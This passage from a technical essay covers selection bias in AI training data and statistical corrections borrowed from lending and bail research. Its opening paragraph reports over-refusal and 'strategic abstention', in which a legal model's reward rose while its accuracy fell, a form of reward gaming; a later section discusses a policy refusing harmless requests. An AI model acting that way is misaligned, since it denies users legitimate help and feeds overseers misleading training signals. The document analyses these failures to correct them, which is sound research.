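The case for a refusal loop rests mainly on this analogy with apple tasting. Over-refusal is a recognized problem, which Lambert discusses in his chapter on over-optimization, but a model can refuse too much because its raters or instructions favored caution. *Better Call Reward* (2026) documents a related failure, "strategic abstention", in a legal reasoning model. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the reward rose while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. This suggests that a flawed reward can favor declining to answer, but it does not show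 that refusals deprived the model of data that would have corrected it.

### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

Developers can collect new comparisons after each round of training, using responses from the latest policy. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four such rounds with a small language model, using a larger reward model in place of raters. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, the larger reward model labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy.

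The gap between learned and true reward narrowed over the rounds. When each round's training restarted from the original model, the first round's policy fell to negative true scores at KL divergences above about 200, while the later policies stayed positive. Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because it had more data. But reward models trained only on the latest round also did much better than the first one, with about the same number of comparisons. That improvement must come largely from which responses the stand-in labelled. This is good evidence that missing coverage caused much of the original problem.

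Most methods gained little after the third round. Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns from their formula for reinforcement learning. If a policy travels a total distance d over k rounds of equal length, with fresh labels each time, the final reward rises by

β × d × log k

compared with a single round. A second round therefore adds 0.69βd, but a fourth adds only 0.29βd. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

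Later rounds did not always fix a policy that had already gone wrong. When Wolf and colleagues continued training from the previous round's policy, it degraded further and did not recover. Restarting from the original model each round was more reliable, but it limits how far the policy can improve. They also tried scoring each response with the lowest score any reward model so far had given it. With larger reward models, this worked almost as well as pooling the data.

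Fresh comparisons are most useful for correcting scores that are too high. If the reward model overrates a response, the policy starts to produce it, raters see it, and the next reward model gives it a lower score. But the policy stops producing responses that the reward model underrates, so raters have no chance to correct those scores. If a policy nearly always refuses a harmless kind of request, further comparisons of its responses would do little to change that. The developer needs answers that the current policy would not give, and could get them by having another model answer a random sample of the refused requests, much like a lender's audit loans. Raters could then judge those answers before any user sees them.

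## Which corrections work on AI training data

Whether a correction from lending or bail works on AI training data depends on whether the developer knows each case's propensity, whether there is overlap, and whether anyone can still obtain the missing outcome. The table gives the answers for four kinds of data.

| Data | Does the developer know the propensity? | Is there overlap? | Can anyone still obtain the missing outcome? | Most useful correction |
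|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Yes, if the developer wrote the rule | Not if the rule drops every case of some kind | Usually, from old votes or new raters | Keep all votes, and relabel a random sample of the rest |
| Raters | Partly, since nobody knows who never applied | Not for people who always fail the screening | Usually, by hiring some rejected candidates | Assign comparisons at random, and state whose preferences count |
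| User feedback | No | Doubtful, since some users never respond | Partly, since users can ignore a request | Ask a random sample of users, and report a range |
| Agent runs | Yes: 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure | No | Yes, from stored runs or new ones | Keep the failed runs |

Developers have two advantages over lenders. They often control the selection rule, so they can add randomness to it and record each item's probability of being selected. And when an agent fails, the run and its result already exist, so developers don't have to infer what would have happened, as lenders do for applicants they reject.

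### Random selection with known propensities

In the earlier example of three raters who each have a 70% chance of preferring response A, keeping only unanimous comparisons raised A's share to 92.7%. The developer could instead keep all the unanimous comparisons and a random fifth of the split ones, and count each split one five times. This keeps about half of the comparisons, and A's share of the weighted votes averages 70%, the correct figure. Without the weights, it would average 84%.

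The labels in this example are missing not at random, because a comparison's chance of being kept depends on how the raters voted. Weighting still works because the developer chose that chance and knows it for every comparison kept. A lender doesn't know the equivalent chances because it has no record of what its officers noticed. Weighting can't help if the developer drops every split comparison, because that violates overlap, the requirement that every comparison have some chance of being kept.

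Weighting also makes estimates noisier than they would be with all the data. A developer that has paid for the votes should usually store them all, even if it trains on only some of them.

### Doubly robust preference optimization

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies doubly robust estimation to a different gap in preference data. Raters compare responses from a reference model, but the developer wants to know how people would judge a new policy's responses. The propensity here is the probability that the reference model gives a particular response, not the probability that a comparison stays in the data.

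The method estimates how often raters would prefer the new policy's response to the reference model's. For a prompt where a rater compared y₁ and y₂, the estimate is the average, over responses y from the new policy, of

[ĝ(y, y₁) + ĝ(y, y₂)] ÷ 2 + [w(y₁) − w(y₂)] × [Z − ĝ(y₁, y₂)] ÷ 2

Here ĝ(a, b) is a model's predicted probability that a rater prefers a to b. Z is 1 if the rater preferred y₁ and 0 otherwise, and w(y) is the new policy's probability of giving y divided by the reference model's. The first part is a prediction, and the rest corrects it using the prediction's errors on real comparisons.

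Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B equally often, the new policy always gives A, and 70% of raters prefer A to B. The new policy should win 70% of the time when the reference model gives B and 50% when both give A, for an overall win rate of 60%. If the preference model wrongly predicts an even split between A and B, the first part of the formula gives 50%. Half of the recorded comparisons are between A and B, and the prediction is off by 20 points in those, so the correction adds 10 points and brings the total to 60%.

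Xu and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true value if either the preference model or the reference probabilities are correct. They tested this on synthetic preferences between movie reviews, where the true value was 68.1%. Over 500 simulations, the error became small when either was correct. When both were wrong, the error stayed large and barely shrank beyond 800 comparisons.

They then trained policies to maximize this estimate. With GPT-4o as the judge, the resulting summaries of Reddit posts won 57.5% to 98.5% of the time against those from seven variants of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The results were less clear on the HH-RLHF dialogues. A version that used a Bradley-Terry model won 57% of the time against ordinary reinforcement learning, but was only about as good as standard DPO.

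The method assumes that every sampled pair gets a label, so it does not correct for dropped comparisons. In the example, suppose a filter raises A's recorded share against B from 70% to 92.7% without changing how often the pair appears. The estimate then rises from 60% to about 71%, even if the preference model and the reference probabilities are exactly right. To fix this, the developer would also have to weight each comparison by its chance of staying in the data.

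The proof also requires overlap, meaning that the new policy's probability for a response can't exceed some fixed multiple of the reference model's. In practice, the researchers cap large weights to keep training stable.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Developers rarely have the money to label every pair of responses, so they could choose the pairs that teach the reward model most. Statisticians call this optimal design. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, choose all the pairs before anyone labels them. They describe each response by a list of d numerical features and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of them. If b is the difference between two responses' features, and π(b) is the share of labels spent on that pair, the design minimizes the largest value, over all pairs, of

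bᵀV⁻¹b, where V = Σ π(b) × bbᵀ

This value measures how uncertain the reward model would be about a pair. Comparing two excellent but nearly identical responses barely reduces it, so the design gives priority to pairs that differ in informative ways.

Scheid and colleagues prove that after T labels, the response with the highest learned reward falls short of the best available one by at most about d ÷ √T, ignoring constants and logarithms, where d is the number of features the reward model uses. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. But the first guarantee requires at least d² labels. Liu, Shi and Sun report that a 7-billion-parameter Llama model represents text with 4,096 features, so a reward model that used all of them would need about 17 million labels for the guarantee to apply. The paper by Scheid and colleagues includes no experiments.

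Like other filters that ignore the label, this kind of selection doesn't bias a correct reward model. It can still leave gaps, because an optimal design may assign all the labels to a small set of pairs. Predictions for the other pairs then depend on the assumption that reward is a weighted sum of the features.

Active learning uses the labels collected so far to choose the next pairs. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) look for pairs whose order is still in doubt. An estimated score difference of 0.1 ± 0.5 leaves the order in doubt, while 2 ± 1.5 already shows which response is better, even though that estimate is less precise. Their rule picks the pair for which the margin of error minus the size of the estimated difference is largest.

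This rule was tested on HH-RLHF with features from a fixed language model. Averaged over 50 runs, it predicted preferences more accurately than choosing pairs at random and than four other methods. A common form of optimal design did well at first but then stalled because it ignored the labels. However, standard confidence intervals assume that earlier labels did not influence which pairs were chosen. One of Zhao and Jun's two algorithms therefore has raters label all the chosen pairs again at the end, which adds to the cost.

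Evidence from full training runs is mixed. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt, chose two of the answers, and asked an AI judge which was better. Their methods look for pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. With as little as a sixth of the labels, the resulting data sets matched or beat ones built by fixed rules.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from choosing response pairs actively rather than at random when both responses came from the model in training. The researchers tested one active method on four models with up to 7 billion parameters, using AI judges. Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took about 20 times as long as with random choice, but the active method did prevent some failures. When the researchers trained Gemma 2B to be harmless,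 random choice lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 and 12.4 points with two of the judges, because some runs collapsed. With active choice, the score changed by less than half a point.

The source of the responses may explain the difference. Answers from 30 models vary greatly in quality, so careful selection can help more. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model's own current responses are already informative enough for random pairs to work well. Human disagreement may also reduce the benefit of careful selection. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), a study of simulated control tasks, active selection did not beat random selection for any method when crowdworkers supplied the labels.

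Active choice can also eliminate overlap. One of the methods in *ActiveUltraFeedback* always picks the pair with the largest plausible gap, so every other pair has a propensity of zero. Another draws its quality estimates at random, which gives more pairs a chance of being chosen. A simpler safeguard is to reserve part of the labeling budget for randomly chosen pairs. If a developer has 100,000 pairs and can label 10,000, it could choose 9,000 actively and draw 1,000 at random from the remaining 91,000, so that each random label would represent 91 pairs.

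### Raters as an instrument

The bail studies used differences between judges to learn about missing outcomes. Economists call the assignment of judges an instrument, meaning something that changes who gets selected but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Developers could try the same with raters. Strict raters often skip a comparison or mark both responses as invalid, while lenient raters nearly always choose. If the developer assigns comparisons at random, both groups see similar items, so the extra labels from lenient raters give some information about the comparisons that strict raters left out.

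Chen and colleagues also require that the decision-maker affect only whether the outcome is visible, not the outcome itself. This is easy to meet in court, because the judge decides whether to release a defendant but the defendant decides whether to return. It is harder to meet with reward data, because a rater decides both whether to give a label and which label to give.

Suppose two raters each see 1,000 random comparisons between a long and a short response, and skip some for reasons unrelated to the content. The lenient rater labels 800 and prefers the long response in 480, or 60%. The strict rater labels 500 and prefers it in 350, or 70%. The formula that Chen and colleagues analyze divides the difference in wins for the long response by the difference in labels, which gives 130 ÷ 300, or 43%. This is lower than either rater's rate because the formula treats their difference in taste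 as information about the skipped comparisons.

The instrument is more plausible if one group of people screens comparisons for validity and a separate group judges the ones that pass. Suppose one screener passes 800 of 1,000 comparisons, and the long response wins 480 of those. Another screener passes 500, and the long response wins 315. The formula gives (480 − 315) ÷ (800 − 500), or 55%, compared with 60% and 63% in the data that each screener passed. This estimate still assumes that the extra 300 comparisons are typical of all 1,000. Without that assumption, the long response's true win rate could be anywhere from 48% to 68%.

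No published study seems to have tested this method on raters. It would be most useful for old data, where the developer knows who screened what but can no longer get new labels. Otherwise, asking other raters to judge the skipped comparisons is simpler and requires fewer assumptions.

Random assignment is useful even without an instrumental variable. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the gold standard as randomly assigning prompts and responses across a representative group of people. This prevents the confounding that can arise when people judge answers to their own prompts.

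### Whose preferences to estimate

Raters can disagree without any of them being wrong, whereas a loan applicant either would repay or would not. A developer therefore has to decide whose preferences to measure. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) makes this choice explicit by defining the correct preference for a comparison as the average over a chosen population of raters.

In the earlier screening example, an agreement test reduced a minority's share of the rater pool from 20% to 7.7%. The developer could restore the original balance by counting each minority rater 2.6 times and each majority rater 0.87 times. But the minority raters who passed may agree with the researchers more than those who failed, and weighting would not correct for that.

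The weights also don't establish that 20%, the minority's share of job candidates, is the right target. Suppose the minority makes up 35% of the chatbot's users, and the developer weights to that share instead. On a prompt where the two groups always disagree, the majority's response would get 65% of the weighted votes rather than 80%, and the learned score difference would fall from 1.39 to 0.62. The developer might instead want the views of experts or of the people an answer affects, and preference data can't determine which group to choose.

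### Asking users at random

User feedback is the hardest of the four to correct because the developer doesn't know the propensities. The methods described earlier use assumptions instead, such as prior beliefs about how often dissatisfied users click or, in Wang and colleagues' ImplicitRM, the assumption that a copied answer satisfied the user.

Developers control which users they ask for ratings. Suppose a chatbot asks for a rating in 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, and 300 users answer, 240 of them positively. Choosing the conversations at random removes one source of selection, but 700 users didn't answer, so the true satisfaction rate across the 1,000 conversations could be anywhere from 24% (if none of the 700 were satisfied) to 94% (if all of them were).

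The developer could narrow this range by randomly varying the request. Suppose it offers another 1,000 users a small reward for answering, and 500 answer, 360 of them positively. The range is now 36% to 86%. The reward also works as an instrument if it changes how many people answer but not what they say. It brought in 200 extra answers, 120 of them positive, which suggests a satisfaction rate of 60%. This estimate is well below the 80% among users who answered without a reward, but it assumes that users who answered only because of the reward are typical of all users.

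Paid raters can judge the conversations that users left unrated, but as the BlenderBot data showed, outsiders often disagree with users.

### Keeping failed runs

Inverse propensity weighting can't correct a dataset that contains only successful agent runs, because failed runs had zero probability of being included. But the developer can keep the failed runs in the dataset instead of discarding them.

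Even a count of the failures for each method the agent tried lets the developer calculate that method's success rate. The full failed runs are more useful, and developers can keep them without training the agent to repeat the failures, either by masking the harmful steps or by using the runs only to estimate how likely each action is to succeed.

A developer that has deleted its failures can often produce new ones by running the old model on the same tasks, whereas a lender can't offer last year's loans again. Rerunning tasks is harder when they involve live systems, because a website may have changed since the first attempt. When grading is expensive, the developer can also choose which results to check. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) builds this choice into reinforcement learning.

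Stored failures are less useful if the grader is often wrong, so developers should check samples of both passes and failures. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) explains why one random sample may not be enough. In its example, a language model looks for a feature that 13% of job postings have, and misses it in 55% of those. A random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 of these mistakes. The paper recommends sampling separately from the postings that the model flagged and those it didn't, and concentrating the second sample where mistakes are most likely. A developer looking for correct work that a test suite rejected could likewise sample more heavily from failed runs that came close to passing, as long as the developer recorded each run's chance of selection.

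### Auditing discarded comparisons

Suppose a developer collects 100,000 comparisons between longer and shorter responses and discards 30,000 as unclear. The longer response wins 70% of the remaining 70,000. Without more information, its win rate across all 100,000 could be anywhere from 49% to 79%.

The developer then picks 1,000 of the discarded comparisons at random and has new raters judge them. The longer response wins half. The estimate for all the comparisons is

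0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50% = 64%

The standard error, a typical size for the error from random sampling, is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) for the discarded group, or about 1.6 percentage points. Because that group makes up 30% of the data, the audit adds only about 0.5 points of error to the overall figure. Relabelling 1% of the comparisons has replaced a 30-point range with an estimate that is probably within one point of the truth. A developer that still has the original votes and trusts them can get the answer without paying for new labels.

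An audit with about 1,000 labels can reveal a problem without providing enough data to fix it. If the discarded comparisons cover 20 topics equally, each topic gets about 50 labels and has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Halving that error would take four times as many labels. A developer that finds a large difference may need to change its filter and label many more of the comparisons it used to discard.

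If the new raters skip the same difficult comparisons as the original raters, the audit's labels will also be selective. If the original raters were exhausted, new raters working under the same conditions could repeat their errors.

An AI judge can reduce the number of human labels an audit needs. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the basic method, in which the AI labels everything, people label a random sample, and the auditor subtracts the AI's average error on that sample from its overall result. If the AI prefers the longer response in 58% of the discarded comparisons, and overstates people's preference for it by 8 points in the audited sample, the corrected figure is 50%. The standard error falls from 1.6 points to about 1.0 if the AI and the raters agree on 90% of the audited comparisons, but only to 1.4 if they agree on 80%.

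Choosing which cases to audit modestly reduces the number of human labels needed even further. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), a learned selection rule required 10.4% fewer human labels than random auditing to reach the same precision. Auditing the cases where the AI judge was uncertain did no better than random auditing, and auditing those where AI judges disagreed did much worse.

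Developers can use the same correction to train a model, but a small audit then gives a noisy training signal. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that if a correction removes all of the AI's bias, its variance cannot normally fall below a level proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of human labels. Adding more AI labels doesn't help. Their method accepts some bias in return for less noise. The ideal weight on the human correction is

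a = B² ÷ (B² + S ÷ n)

where B is the size of the AI labels' bias and S ÷ n is the lowest variance an unbiased correction can reach. If B² and S ÷ n are equal, the best weight is one half, and the expected squared error is half that of the best unbiased correction. Frankel and colleagues report better results than earlier methods of this kind when human labels are scarce, on models with up to 3 billion parameters. But the human labels must be a random sample of the cases that matter. If they come only from comparisons that survived a filter, the method corrects the AI toward the filtered data.

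### Cases that are unsafe to label

Audits of AI data are often safer than audits of loans or bail decisions, because raters can judge a dangerous answer before any user sees it, and an agent can run in an isolated copy of a system where deleting a database does no harm. However, raters may have to read disturbing material, and a copied system may not react as the real one would.

Some outcomes appear only in the real world, such as whether months of advice from a chatbot worsened a person's health. Others would be too harmful to allow even once, so the propensity must stay at zero and the developer has to rely on expert judgement or report a range. Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 actions on a live system and a safety filter blocks 2,000 of them. If 0.1% of the allowed actions cause harm, the harm rate without the filter could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 2.1%. Experts could narrow that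 range by reviewing a random sample of the blocked actions, but the result would depend on how well they predict harm they can't observe.
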